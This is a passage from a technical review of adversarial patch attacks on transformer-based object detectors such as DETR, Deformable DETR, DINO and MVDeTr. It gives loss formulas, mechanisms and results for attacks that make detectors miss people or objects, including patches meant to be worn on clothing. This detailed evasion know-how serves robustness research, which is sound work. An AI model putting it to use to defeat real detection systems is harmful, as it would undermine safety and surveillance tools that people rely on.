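The second form follows because the key is the same in every term. The loss therefore pushes the key of the patch's token in the direction of $\bar q$, the average query vector. The gradient of the loss with respect to that key is $\bar q/\sqrt{d'}$, which doesn't shrink when the attention weight is close to 0 or 1.

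A transformer has many heads and layers, and an attacker can't know in advance which are easiest to capture. Averaging the loss over all of them might reward many small shifts in attention that have little effect. For classifiers, Lovisotto and colleagues instead combine the losses with a smooth maximum, $\log\sum e^{L}$, which gives most weight to the heads and layers where the attack is already doing well. They also divide each head's queries and keys by their average length, because otherwise a head with long vectors would dominate. With this normalization, the attack with momentum reduced ViT-B's accuracy to 0.1%, but without it, accuracy remained at 81.6%.

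The attack on DETR uses the loss for the first encoder layer only and takes the ordinary maximum over its heads. The attacker minimises

$$L=L_{\mathrm{bg}}-L_{\mathrm{att}}$$

where $L_{\mathrm{bg}}$ is the output loss that moves predictions towards the no-object class. Each step changes every pixel of the patch by the same amount. This amount shrinks over time, and the DETR experiments used 1,000 steps.

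Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, had a similar idea at about the same time but placed their loss after the softmax. They add up the attention weights that the patch's token $p$ receives from every token $i$, in every head $h$ and layer $l$, and maximise

$$J=J_{\mathrm{CE}}+\lambda\sum_{l,h,i}\alpha^{(l,h)}_{ip}$$

with $J_{\mathrm{CE}}$ as the ordinary classification loss and $\lambda=0.002$. Where the gradients of the two parts conflict, a correction removes the conflicting component. Patch-Fool also chooses its position: it replaces the part of the image whose token receives the most attention in the fifth layer. Fu and colleagues tested it only on image classifiers.

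Patch-Fool's loss can have a very small gradient because it contains the softmax. Lovisotto and colleagues compared the losses using the same optimiser and patch position, so their comparison excludes Patch-Fool's choice of location. ViT-B's accuracy fell to 17.5% with the Patch-Fool loss, 3.1% with the ordinary loss, and 0.1% with the ordinary loss plus the logit loss. On DeiT-B, adding the logit loss made the attack slightly weaker, leaving accuracy at 19.3% compared with 16.8% for the ordinary loss alone. A variant that targets the single token used for classification lowered accuracy to 13.1%, but DETR has no such token.

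More recent work on DETR supports the choice of logits. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) attack the encoder without a patch, changing every pixel of the image by at most 8 steps out of 255. One of their losses spreads the attention of object tokens evenly over the image. It lowered the mAP of the ResNet-50 DETR from 42.1 to 0.97 when applied before the softmax, and to 7.96 when applied after it. A second loss, which reverses the order of the logits, lowered the mAP to 1.28 before the softmax and 7.45 after it.

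### Three conditions that help the attacker

Lovisotto and colleagues studied an artificial attention head to find out when a single token can capture nearly all queries. Its tokens have random features with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The queries are the tokens multiplied by $-w$, and the keys are the tokens multiplied by $w$. The attacker may change each feature of one token by at most $\varepsilon$. The attack succeeds if, for at least 95% of the queries, that token receives at least 99% of the attention weight.

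The attacker's best simple move is to subtract $\varepsilon$ from every feature of the token. This shifts its key by $-w\varepsilon$ in each of the $d'$ dimensions, and the average query is $-w\mu$ in each dimension. The average logit therefore rises by

$$\frac{d'\cdot w\mu\cdot w\varepsilon}{\sqrt{d'}}=w^2\,\varepsilon\,\mu\,\sqrt{d'}$$

In this expression, all three conditions reduce the change that the attacker needs: larger projection weights $w$, a higher dimension $d'$ and a larger mean $\mu$. Lovisotto and colleagues found the same in their simulations. The projection weights have the strongest effect, since doubling $w$ quadruples the gain, while $d'$ must increase sixteenfold to quadruple it.

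The mean matters because it makes the queries alike. For example, a key at $(3,0)$ has a dot product of 12 with each of the queries $(4,1)$, $(4,0)$ and $(4,-1)$. If the queries are centred on zero, at $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the products are 3, −3 and 0, and any change to the key that raises its product with the first query lowers its product with the second. In the artificial head, the gain varies between queries by about $w^2\varepsilon$, so the average gain is $\mu\sqrt{d'}$ times as large as this variation. With $\mu=1$ and DETR's 32 dimensions per head, this factor is 5.7, and almost every query shifts towards the patch. With $\mu=0$, the average gain is zero.

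Trained transformers seem to meet these conditions at least partly. The largest singular value of the combined query and key projections measures how much they can amplify a vector. In ViT-B's first layer, it was 60.96 after training, compared with 0.80 for random starting weights. In DETR's encoder, it rose from about 1.3 to between 7.93 and 49.82, depending on the layer. The inputs are also usually uncentred, because the normalisation layers and projections in transformers include learned offsets.

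### Why the attack targets DETR's first encoder layer

Lovisotto and colleagues suspected that the step from the convolutional backbone to the encoder is especially fragile, because the backbone can produce very large activations. DETR's design gives this some support. In Carion and colleagues' equations, layer normalisation, which rescales each token's features to a standard range, comes after the attention step, so the first encoder layer receives the backbone's features without it. A patch that provokes an extreme response in one cell can produce a very long key there, and the softmax exaggerates the difference. In later layers, the tokens have already been normalised, which limits how far one of them can stand out.

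Other measurements make the first layer look less suitable. Its projections amplify the least of all six layers, with a largest singular value of 7.93. Small gradients are also least serious there, since the gradient through the attention weights is only about five times smaller than the gradient through the values. The extra loss may therefore help on DETR less because of saturation than because it gives the patch a direct target near the input, instead of one at the end of the decoder.

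Lovisotto and colleagues did not report a comparison of layers for DETR. When they targeted single layers in classifiers, they found no common pattern, as the first layer was the best target in ViT-B but one of the worst in DeiT-B. Jayasundara and colleagues compared DETR's six encoder layers and found the last most vulnerable to their whole-image attack. Targeting the last layer left an mAP of 0.97, compared with 3.60 for the first and 7.36 for the third. Attacking all six together was no better than attacking the last alone. They attribute the last layer's vulnerability to its direct connection to the decoder. Their attack makes a small change to every pixel, which can alter all the object tokens at once, so the best layer for it may not be the best one for a patch.

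### Results on four versions of DETR

The test used the same 100 COCO images as the attack on the outputs alone, resized to 800 pixels on the shorter side. Lovisotto and colleagues centred the patch at pixel (80, 80) and targeted the token whose receptive field is centred there. They ignored predicted and labelled boxes that were more than half covered by the patch, so that the score would not just reflect what happened under it. The table gives the mAP for patches of 64 by 64 pixels.

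| Version of DETR | No patch | Output loss only | Attention loss only | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.00 | 34.91 | 29.52 | 21.03 |
| ResNet-50, higher resolution | 54.25 | 17.67 | 15.03 | 7.34 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.41 | 31.76 | 2.05 | 2.07 |
| ResNet-101, higher resolution | 56.74 | 34.71 | 10.18 | 4.19 |

With patches of this size, the attention loss alone did more damage than the output loss in all four models, although it contains no information about boxes or classes. On the standard ResNet-101 model, adding the output loss did no further damage. When the patch shrank to 48 by 48 pixels, the attention loss no longer did more damage than the output loss on the ResNet-50 models. Either loss alone left about 42 on the standard version, while on the higher-resolution version the attention loss left 32.60 and the output loss left 27.69. Using both losses still did more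 damage than using the output loss alone for every model and patch size.

The two standard models have the same kind of encoder, with dense attention over the same number of tokens, but the 64-pixel patch left the ResNet-50 model with an mAP of 21.03 and the ResNet-101 model with almost nothing. Even the 48-pixel patch reduced the ResNet-101 model to 9.80. Dense attention makes the attack possible, but its success also depends on how the patch can affect a single token through the backbone and the trained projections. Lovisotto and colleagues observe that the models with the larger backbone are more vulnerable but do not explain why. The deeper backbone may produce larger responses, but nobody seems to have measured them under this attack.

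Quadrupling the number of tokens did not consistently protect the model. With ResNet-50, the higher-resolution model did worse under attack than the standard one, but with ResNet-101 it did slightly better. This fits the softmax calculation, in which the extra tokens raise the required lead by only 1.4.

The four models start with unusually high scores here, between 53 and 57, compared with the 42.0 to 44.9 that Carion and colleagues report on all 5,000 validation images. A sample of 100 images contains few examples of many of COCO's 80 classes, so differences of a few points between models may be chance, but the drops of 30 to 50 points are far too large to be due to chance.

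### Whether a single token causes the damage

A patch of 64 by 64 pixels affects more than one token, because the receptive fields of many neighbouring cells overlap it. The damage could come from a whole region of corrupted features. To test this, Lovisotto and colleagues ran the backbone on both the patched and clean images. They then replaced only the targeted token in the patched feature map with its clean counterpart and ran the rest of DETR on the result.

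| Version of DETR | Output loss only: patched → one token restored | Both losses: patched → one token restored |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.91 → 38.96 | 21.03 → 51.85 |
| ResNet-50, higher resolution | 17.67 → 17.51 | 7.34 → 52.92 |
| ResNet-101 | 31.76 → 33.35 | 2.07 → 48.85 |
| ResNet-101, higher resolution | 34.71 → 35.67 | 4.19 → 56.61 |

When the attack used both losses, restoring one token out of at least 625 recovered nearly all of the lost mAP. Most of the damage therefore depended on that token, and the other tokens the patch had altered did little harm by themselves. Each token comes from one cell of the feature map, which covers only a small part of the image, so this token must have affected distant objects through the transformer. In this attack, the backbone turns the patch into an abnormal token, and the attention layers carry its effect to the rest of the image.

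Restoring the same token barely changed the effect of patches made with the output loss alone, so these patches must have worked through other tokens, or through several together. In these tests, they did less damage to DETR than the patches that relied on that token.

The experiment does not isolate the attention weights. Replacing a cell of the feature map restores both the token's key and its value vector, and it also corrects everything that later encoder layers and the decoder's cross-attention receive from that token. Restoring only the key in the first layer, while leaving the harmful value in place, would separate these effects. The attention-only patches come close to providing this evidence by attacking attention instead of restoring it, since their loss rewards only a high logit.

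Classifiers provide some further evidence that attention itself matters. Gu and colleagues trained DeiT-small and the convolutional ResNet-50 in the same way and attacked both with a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, exactly one input token. The patch fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images and ResNet-50 on 30.6%. MLP-Mixer, which also divides the image into tokens but has no attention, was about as robust as ResNet-50. Gu and colleagues then divided all the transformer's attention logits by a temperature $T$ greater than 1 before the softmax, which made it more robust with little loss of accuracy on clean images. In the example with 625 tokens, a temperature of 2 would turn a lead of 11 into 5.5 and reduce the patch's share of attention from 99% to 28%. This makes the attack harder but not impossible, because an attacker who knows about the temperature can aim for a lead of 22.

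### How general the attack is

*Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* questions whether one patch can attract all tokens equally well, arguing that objects and background have such different features that a single key can hardly match the queries of both. Its attention map shows the strongest change near the patch. In its test of Patch-Fool on DETR, the average gain in attention was 1.3 times as large on object tokens as on background tokens. Much of the patch's effect therefore fell on background, which contains no objects to hide.

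This is a reasonable objection to drawing attention from everywhere, but it does not contradict the results for Attention-Fool, because the two studies use their patches differently. *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* trains one patch on a collection of pedestrian photographs for use on new ones, so the patch's key would have to match the queries of many scenes. Lovisotto and colleagues optimise a separate patch for each photograph, so its key has to match only that photograph's queries. Patches optimised this way may be of little use on another image, as Gu and colleagues found that their own single-image patches hardly transferred.

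Attention-Fool is also a white-box attack, because the attacker needs the queries and keys inside the model. Random search, which needs only the model's outputs, was much weaker on the classifiers, leaving ViT-B with 49.8% accuracy. Attention-Fool also depends on dense attention. Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023) found in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* that it had little effect on Deformable DETR, even with larger patches.

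Lovisotto and colleagues included no convolutional detector in this test, which is the main gap for comparing the two kinds of detector. They did compare transformers with ResNet-50 as classifiers, with patches in the corner and in the centre, but a classifier does not have to find several objects in different places. A convolutional detector might not have coped with a small patch in the corner either. Liu and colleagues' DPatch disabled Faster R-CNN almost completely from the same corner, although that detector has no attention to capture.

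## Patches against detectors with deformable attention

The computation required for dense attention grows with the square of the number of tokens, so fine feature maps require a great deal of it. Dense attention is also slow to train. DETR's attention weights start out almost even across the image, and the model needs 500 epochs of training. *Deformable DETR* (Zhu, Su et al., 2020) replaced dense attention with deformable attention, in which each token attends to only a few points, at positions predicted from the token's own features. The resulting detector reached 43.8 AP on COCO after 50 epochs, compared with 42.0 for DETR after 500, and its AP on small objects was 26.4, compared with DETR's 20.5.

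Attention-Fool relies on a key that every token attends to, but deformable attention doesn't compare queries with keys. An attacker can instead try to change the locations from which tokens sample features.

### How a token picks its points

For a token $q$ with features $z_q$ and position $p_q$, Zhu and colleagues define the output as

$$\mathrm{DeformAttn}(z_q,p_q,x)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}W_m\sum_{k=1}^{K}A_{mqk}\,W'_m\,x(p_q+\Delta p_{mqk})$$

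Here $x(\cdot)$ is the feature map at a given position, $m$ indexes the heads and $k$ indexes the points that each head samples. The matrices $W_m$ and $W'_m$ are learned. The offset $\Delta p_{mqk}$ gives the position of a point relative to the token, and $A_{mqk}$ is the weight of that point. A linear projection of $z_q$ produces both, and a softmax makes each head's weights add up to 1. Most points fall between cells, so the model interpolates between the four nearest cells.

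Deformable DETR applies this to four feature maps at once, with cells 8, 16, 32 and 64 pixels wide. For each token, each of its eight heads reads four points on every map, for a total of 128 points. An image of 768 by 768 pixels gives 12,240 tokens, so each head makes about 196,000 readings per layer, compared with about 150 million comparisons under dense attention.

At the start of training, each of the eight heads samples points in a different direction, at distances of one to four cells. Nothing limits the offsets after that. Zhu and colleagues' visualisations show that the trained points adapt to the size and shape of the object.

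### Why one attractive key no longer draws every token

In dense attention, a patch can raise its own weight because the weight depends on the patch's key, whereas in deformable attention the weight depends only on the query token. For example, if a simplified head samples four points with scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the softmax gives them weights of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. A patch under the last point has a weight of 0.08 whatever its pixels are, unless they also change the query token's features. A query token with no sampling point on the patch gets no information from it.

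The patch still determines the value at its own location, and an extreme value could do harm even at a weight of 0.08. The number of tokens that would receive it depends on the feature map. Every token reads 32 points on each map, so cells on the coarse maps are read more often because there are far fewer of them. If all points fall inside a 768-pixel image, the averages for one layer are as follows.

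| Width of a cell in pixels | Cells in the map | Average readings per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9,216 | 43 |
| 16 | 2,304 | 170 |
| 32 | 576 | 680 |
| 64 | 144 | 2,720 |

A patch that corrupts a cell of the coarsest map can therefore affect many more tokens than one that corrupts only fine cells. These are averages, and tokens probably sample a patch on empty background less often, since the trained sampling points tend to fall on or near objects.

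### How far the effect of a patch can spread

Because the offsets are a linear function of the token's features, a change $\delta z_q$ in the features moves point $k$ by

$$\delta(\Delta p_{qk})=U_k\,\delta z_q$$

where $U_k$ is the learned projection for that point. If the patch has not changed the token's features, its points stay where they were. In the first encoder layer, the features come straight from the backbone, so a patch can redirect only the tokens whose receptive fields include it.

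Suppose the patch is in a corner and a dog stands in the middle of the image, where the patch doesn't change the backbone's features. In the first layer, the dog's tokens read from the same positions as they would without the patch. If one of these positions is near the corner, the token reads a corrupted value. This changes the token's features, so its sampling positions can move in the second layer, perhaps onto the patch. Other tokens that read from it are then affected too.

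With the offsets that Zhu and colleagues use at the start of training, this chain could advance up to 256 pixels per layer on the coarsest map, enough to cross a 768-pixel image in three layers. The actual distance depends on the offsets learned in training. The spread resembles the growth of a receptive field in a convolutional network, except that a patch can also change which locations the next layer samples.

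The limit in the first layer assumes a convolutional backbone. In RF-DETR, attention in the backbone can carry a patch's effect to distant tokens before deformable attention begins.

### Four attacks on the sampling points

Alam and colleagues designed four white-box attacks that move the sampling points, which they call pointers. A source patch changes the offsets, and a target is the location that the points should move towards or away from. For the inward pointer attack, they minimise the sum of two losses:

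$$L_{\mathrm{in}}=\sum_{l,h}\frac{1}{DQK}\sum_{q,d,k}\left\lVert p_q+\Delta p_{lhqdk}-T_k\right\rVert^2$$

$$L_{\mathrm{att}}=-\sum_{l,h}\frac{1}{DQK}\sum_{q,d,k}a_{lhqdk}$$

The sums run over layers $l$, heads $h$, tokens $q$, feature maps $d$ and points $k$. $Q$, $D$ and $K$ are the numbers of tokens, maps and points, $T_k$ is the target location for point $k$, and $a$ is the score of a point before the softmax. The pointer loss $L_{\mathrm{in}}$ is zero when every point lies on its target. The outward pointer attack reverses the sign of this loss to drive the points away from their targets. The other two attacks also use the detector's training loss, $L_{\mathrm{model}}$.

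| Attack | Patch | Loss that the attacker minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Inward pointer | Source | $L_{\mathrm{in}}+L_{\mathrm{att}}$ |
| Outward pointer | Source | $-L_{\mathrm{in}}+L_{\mathrm{att}}$ |
| Standalone patch | Source and target in one | $L_{\mathrm{in}}+L_{\mathrm{att}}-L_{\mathrm{model}}$ |
| Collaborative patches | Source | $L_{\mathrm{in}}+L_{\mathrm{att}}$ |
| Collaborative patches | Target | $-L_{\mathrm{model}}$ |

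In the collaborative attack, the source patch directs the tokens' attention to the target patch, which supplies features that cause detection errors. Alam and colleagues imagine the source on a T-shirt and the target on a stationary bag or tent. The two pointer attacks need the model's weights, but not labels or knowledge of the training loss.

Interpolation uses only the four cells around a sampling point, so the gradient of an ordinary detection loss shows how the output would change if the point moved slightly. It contains no information about a harmful patch 300 pixels away. A separate pointer loss gives the attacker a direction in which to move the point at any distance from the patch. For tokens whose backbone features the patch does not affect, however, the first-layer terms of this loss are constant, so the attacker can reduce only the terms for later layers.

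The attention loss is harder to justify. It rewards higher scores for all of a head's points, but adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output. An attacker could therefore lower this loss indefinitely without changing the attention weights. The pointer loss probably accounts for most of the attack's effect.

### Results on Deformable DETR

Alam and colleagues optimised their patches on 360 COCO images and tested them on 40 others, so the patches had to work on new images, unlike those of Lovisotto and colleagues. The patches were 12 to 48 pixels on a side in images of 768 by 768 pixels, so even the largest covered less than 0.4% of the image. In the collaborative attack, the two patches together had about the same area as the single patch in the other attacks.

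The standalone and collaborative attacks reduced AP to 0% even with small patches, but the two pointer attacks needed larger ones. For comparison, Alam and colleagues tested an attack designed for dense attention, which did little damage at any patch size. The supplement to the published version, *Adversarial Attention Deficit* (2025), gives exact figures for a test with several patches in each image. The attacker either optimised a separate patch for each position or used one patch at all positions, averaging the gradients across positions. Clean AP was about 50%.

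| Attack | AP with separate patches (%) | AP with one shared patch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense-attention attack | 47.3 | 46.1 |
| Inward pointer | 15.6 | 13.2 |
| Outward pointer | 6.6 | 11.6 |
| Standalone patch | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Collaborative patches | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The pointer attacks in this table removed at least two thirds of the detector's AP, even though their losses include no box or class terms. The outward attack did at least as well as the inward one, so it is enough to stop the tokens from reading useful locations, even if they do not read from the malicious patch.

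Heatmaps of the collaborative attack show more points gathering on the target as the optimisation proceeds. In one run, AP fell from 47% after the first round to 20% after the 25th and 0% after the 50th. This fits the intended mechanism, although a patch that damaged the features in some other way could also shift the points as a side effect.

Alam and colleagues did not train a patch on the detection loss alone as a control for the standalone and collaborative attacks. Such a patch might have caused much of the damage on its own, so the results do not show how much the pointer loss added.

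The attacks did more damage as the number of source patches rose from one to four with a single target, and as the number of targets rose with a single source. Alam and colleagues attribute the effect of extra targets to the shorter distance from each token to the nearest target. But every patch measured 12 by 12 pixels, so four patches also gave the attacker four times the area of one.

Alam and colleagues also varied the number of attention layers and found deeper models harder to attack. They suggest that deeper models learn more intricate relationships between tokens. Depth also helps the patch's effect spread, which by itself should make a model easier to attack. But each extra layer predicts another set of points that the same patch must redirect, and this may outweigh the wider spread.

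Forty COCO images contain only about 280 objects on average, so the difference between 0.3% and 0.4% is meaningless, but a fall from 50% to nearly zero cannot be due to chance. The attack's strength outside the digital test is less certain. The equations add the patch to the image without keeping the pixels within the valid colour range. If the code doesn't either, some of the effect may come from colours that no camera could record.

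### How fair the test of the older attack was

Alam and colleagues combined Attention-Fool and Patch-Fool into one baseline, drawing mainly on Attention-Fool. Their published loss maximises the normalised attention weights, whereas Attention-Fool acts on the logits to avoid the softmax's weak gradients. They do not explain what the loss means in a detector whose tokens have no keys. The baseline may therefore be weaker than the best attack of this type.

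Another result in the supplement raises doubts about how well the baselines were tuned. Noise over the whole image, limited to 8, 16 or 32 steps out of 255, left Deformable DETR's AP at exactly 50.0%, and even a limit of 255 steps left it at 17.1%. The images were standardised, which may make these limits stricter than they look, but an optimised attack with that much freedom should have destroyed detection. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* found DETR and its variants vulnerable to even basic whole-image attacks, so the noise in the supplement was probably random or poorly optimised.

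A separate test in *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* helps show how much of a patch's effect carries over from dense to deformable attention. All the patches in this test were made on the original DETR and then placed on people. The figures are drops in person AP on the INRIA pedestrian photographs at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Patch made on DETR | Drop on Deformable DETR | Drop on DINO |
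|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch, background scores only | 36.48 | 16.68 |
| Patch-Fool, attention from all tokens | 42.54 | 12.53 |
| AdvPatch plus attention from object tokens | 49.28 | 33.55 |
| Full Localized Query Attack | 56.62 | 38.45 |

Without a patch, AP was 81.19 for Deformable DETR and 84.98 for DINO. Patches made using a detector with dense attention can clearly harm detectors with deformable attention, at least when the patches lie on the object. Little of this harm seems to depend on attracting every token's attention, since Patch-Fool lowered AP by only 6 points more than AdvPatch on Deformable DETR and by 4 points less on DINO.

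The loss that draws attention only from the object's own tokens added 13 and 17 points. This makes sense if a person's tokens tend to sample other parts of the same person, because many of their sampling points would then land on or near the patch without redirection. The smaller drops on DINO are harder to interpret because the DINO model in this test also had a different backbone, a Swin Transformer.

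The Localized Query Attack is the closest recent work to a patch attack on the attention of DINO, but it optimises its patch on the original DETR. No published patch attack seems to directly target the attention of RT-DETR or RF-DETR. The evidence on sampling points therefore comes mainly from Deformable DETR and one detector that combines images from several cameras.

### Several cameras and one ground plane

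That detector is MVDeTr, which Hou (2021) designed in *Multiview Detection with Shadow Transformer (and View-Coherent Data Augmentation)* to find people hidden from some cameras but visible to others. It projects the features from every camera onto a shared map of the ground and combines them with deformable attention. A token from one camera can attend to points in all the views, so a patch in one view may affect the features the system extracts from another.

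Both patch studies of MVDeTr used Wildtrack, a dataset from seven synchronised cameras around a courtyard. They report multiple object detection accuracy (MODA), which is

$$\mathrm{MODA}=1-\frac{\text{misses}+\text{false positives}}{\text{people present}}$$

A detector can have a MODA of 0 and still find people. If it found 60 of 100 people but also made 60 false detections, its MODA would be 0.

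Tarchoun, Alam and colleagues (2023), in *Fool the Hydra*, compared MVDeTr with MVDet, an older detector that uses convolutions to combine the views. Both extract features with a ResNet-18 backbone. A patch optimised on MVDet and placed on every person in every view lowered MVDet's MODA from 0.873 to 0.229 but left MVDeTr's at 0.903. The patch was made for MVDet's weights, so this result does not show that deformable attention is robust. A direct attack on MVDeTr, which combined a pointer loss with the detection loss and used one patch per view, lowered its MODA by 62.57%, to about 0.34. Recall fell by 46.09%, so MVDeTr still found about half of the people. The rest of the drop in MODA implies roughly 16 false detections for every 100 people.

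Alam and colleagues reduced MVDeTr's MODA to 0 with their collaborative attack. They also varied the number of attacked cameras while keeping the total patch area at about 0.2% of the seven images, which avoids the problem with area in the Deformable DETR experiment.

| Cameras with patches | MODA, standalone | MODA, collaborative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.726 | 0.637 |
| 3 | 0.615 | 0.241 |
| 4 | 0.148 | 0.087 |
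| 7 | 0.058 | 0.000 |

Several small patches did more damage than one large patch of the same total area, as expected if each patch can redirect only the tokens it reaches. The collaborative attack also had a clear advantage over the standalone attack here, but not on single images. With three cameras attacked, MODA under the collaborative attack was less than half that under the standalone attack.

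The source and target patches did not have to appear in the same image. With source patches in three cameras' views and target patches in the other four, MODA was 0.375. The experiment had no run with target patches alone, so they may have caused some of this damage on their own.

### Faint changes to the whole image

Jayasundara and colleagues attacked the encoder attention in DINO as well as in DETR. Their attack slightly changes the whole image instead of adding a patch, so it can alter the features of every token before the first encoder layer, and the limits on a patch's reach do not apply.

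For deformable attention, their losses act on the weights of the sampled points but not on the offsets. The results below are for a DINO model with a large Swin Transformer backbone.

| Change that the attack aims for | mAP |
|---|---|
| None, clean images | 56.8 |
| None, random noise of the same size | 56.2 |
| Equal weights for all points | 4.73 |
| Reversed order of the weights | 1.44 |
| Largest weight moved to the least-read point | 1.59 |
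| Weights shuffled among the points | 9.22 |

Sparse attention evidently does not make a detector robust in general. It is less clear whether the attention weights cause the collapse. In one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, each head read only one point, so its weight was always 1. The model still reached 41.4 AP, compared with 43.8 for the full version. A detector can therefore work well without learned attention weights, although a model trained with them may depend on them. Since the offsets and weights are computed from the same features, a perturbation that changes the weights is likely to move the points too.

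*Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) describes another whole-image attack, which optimises a detection loss and learns which regions of the image to change most. This attack left DINO with a ResNet-50 backbone at 5.3 mAP, while equalising the attention weights left it at 4.18. With a ConvNeXt backbone, the figures were 3.9 and 3.98. Targeting attention therefore gave the attacker little or no advantage on these models.

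The perturbations also transferred between detectors with the two kinds of attention. One that Jayasundara and colleagues made on DETR lowered DINO's mAP from 49.2 to 12.19, and one made on DINO lowered DETR's from 42.1 to 12.35. Both detectors had ResNet-50 backbones, so shared weaknesses in the features may explain much of this transfer.

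## How a patch interferes with object queries in the decoder

Attention-Fool and the attacks on sampling points target the encoder, but a DETR-style detector makes its predictions in the decoder, which an attacker who controls only pixels can affect less directly. DETR's 100 object queries are fixed after training, so a patch can change only the encoded image that the queries attend to in cross-attention.

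### What a patch can change

Let $d_n$ be the vector that object query $n$ has built up before a cross-attention step, and let $e_m$ be the encoded feature of image token $m$. In the architecture of Carion and colleagues, the output of the step is

$$\tilde d_n=\mathrm{LN}\Big(d_n+\sum_{m=1}^{M}u_{nm}\Big),\qquad u_{nm}=\sum_h \alpha^{h}_{nm}\,W_O^hW_V^h\,e_m$$

Here $\alpha^h_{nm}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to token $m$, the matrices $W$ are learned, and LN is layer normalisation. The vector $u_{nm}$ is the contribution of token $m$. A patch changes $e_m$ for the tokens it affects, which alters their contributions and attention weights. The term $d_n$, called the residual, skips the attention computation through a residual connection.

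In the first decoder layer, $d_n$ starts at zero and receives no information from the image before cross-attention. DETR adds the learned object query only when it computes attention weights. The 100 query vectors used in this layer's cross-attention are therefore the same for every image, and an attacker with the model's weights can compute them in advance. From the second layer on, $d_n$ also contains information from earlier cross-attention, including any that came from the patch. The queries attend to one another before each cross-attention step, so one corrupted query can affect others.

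### The residual in later layers

*Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* measures the cosine similarity between the output of each cross-attention step in DETR and its residual. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The measured similarity rises with each decoder layer. The researchers conclude that a patch loses influence in later layers, because it enters cross-attention only through the encoded tokens.

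The measurement is weak evidence for that conclusion. If the image's contribution is perpendicular to the residual and equally long, the similarity is 0.71, and it rises to 0.95 if the residual is three times as long. But a contribution that points the same way as the residual gives a similarity of 1 however large it is. The residual in later layers also contains information from the image. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *DAB-DETR* that the first cross-attention step brings the decoder's vectors into the same space as the image features. If the patch corrupts the output of that step, the residual may preserve the damage.

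The early decoder layers also do much of the detection. Carion and colleagues found that AP rose by 8.2 points between the first and last decoder layers of a model that reaches about 42 AP, so the first layer must already reach about 34. Later layers may resemble their residuals simply because they have less to correct.

### Queries that depend on the image

Later detectors give their queries explicit positions, and some derive those positions from the image. The table covers DETR and the five models on which the Localized Query Attack was tested.

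| Detector | Starting position of a query | Position updated between layers |
|---|---|---|
| DETR | Implicit in a learned vector | No |
| Conditional DETR | Reference point predicted from a learned vector | No |
| Anchor DETR | Learned point | Yes |
| Deformable DETR | Reference position predicted from a learned vector | Yes |
| DAB-DETR | Learned box | Yes |
| DINO | Box chosen from the encoder's output for this image | Yes |

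If the decoder updates query positions between layers, a patch that distorts an early prediction can also shift where the query attends next. A patch can interfere even earlier in *DINO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), which takes the queries' starting positions from the boxes of the highest-ranked encoder features, while the content part of each query remains a learned constant. An optional variant of Deformable DETR derives both position and content from selected features.

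In principle, a patch could therefore take up some of DINO's starting positions or push them away from an object. DINO's training might even help the attacker, because the model learns to correct boxes with small errors but to label boxes with larger errors "no object". A patch that moved a starting box far enough might trigger that label. No published patch attack seems to target the step that selects starting positions.

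### Drawing attention only from the object

The Localized Query Attack, which appeared in the journal *Sensors* in March 2026, is an on-object hiding attack with one loss for the encoder and another for the decoder. Its encoder loss differs from Patch-Fool's in that it ignores the background. If $P$ is the set of tokens under the patch and $O$ the set of tokens inside the person's box, the attack tries to raise

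$$S_{\mathrm{enc}}=\sum_{j\in P}\sum_{i\in O}\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d'}}$$

The patch's key therefore only needs to match the queries for one person, which are similar to each other. During training, the attacker places the patch at a random point in the person's box so that it doesn't depend on one part of the body.

The resulting patch increased attention on object tokens 4.8 times as much as on background tokens, compared with 1.3 times for Patch-Fool. The loss therefore concentrated the effect on object tokens as intended, but this does not show that the extra attention caused the missed detections.

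The published formula is ambiguous. It lists the patch token first, which in the paper's notation would make that token the query, so optimizing the loss would increase the patch's attention to the person. But the stated aim is to redirect the model's focus towards the patch, which requires attention from the person to the patch. The paper also swaps the names of its encoder and decoder losses in one passage, and describes patch tokens as queries in cross-attention, although they supply the keys and values.

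### Splitting the decoder's output

The decoder loss adapts a method from machine translation. In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) split each cross-attention output into contributions from the source sentence and from the residual, which carries information about the words already translated. They found that the residual contributed more when the model attended strongly to the marker at the end of the source sentence. Earlier work had found that this marker's value vector is almost zero, so attending to it adds little and lets the model skip the source.

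That finding suggests a way to attack DETR. A patch token with a strong key and a weak value could absorb a query's attention and give it almost no information about the image. DETR would then probably classify the query as no-object. The Localized Query Attack does nearly the opposite, since it tries to increase the image's share of the output.

It builds a joint attention matrix with a row for each object query. The row lists the contributions of all $M$ encoded tokens, followed by the residual, and the attack divides every entry by the sum of their absolute values. For one feature channel, the residual's share is

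$$\rho_n=\frac{|d_n|}{|d_n|+\sum_{m=1}^{M}|u_{nm}|}$$

The decoder loss is $\log\rho_n$, so minimising it makes the residual less important relative to the image. The researchers chose this indirect approach because each object query tends to cover its own part of the image, so it is hard to pair patch tokens with the right queries.

However, a small residual share does not guarantee a large share for the patch. Suppose the residual has size 6, two ordinary tokens contribute 2 and 1, and the patch's token contributes 1. The residual's share is then 0.6 and the patch's is 0.1. If the patch's contribution grows to 11, the residual's share falls to 0.3 and the patch's rises to 0.55. If the ordinary tokens grow to 8 and 5 instead, the residual's share also falls to 0.3, but the patch's falls to 0.05. The paper also describes suppressing ordinary encoder tokens, but the decoder loss contains only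 the residual's share. The attack therefore relies on the loss that raises background scores to direct the change towards missed detections.

### Balancing the losses

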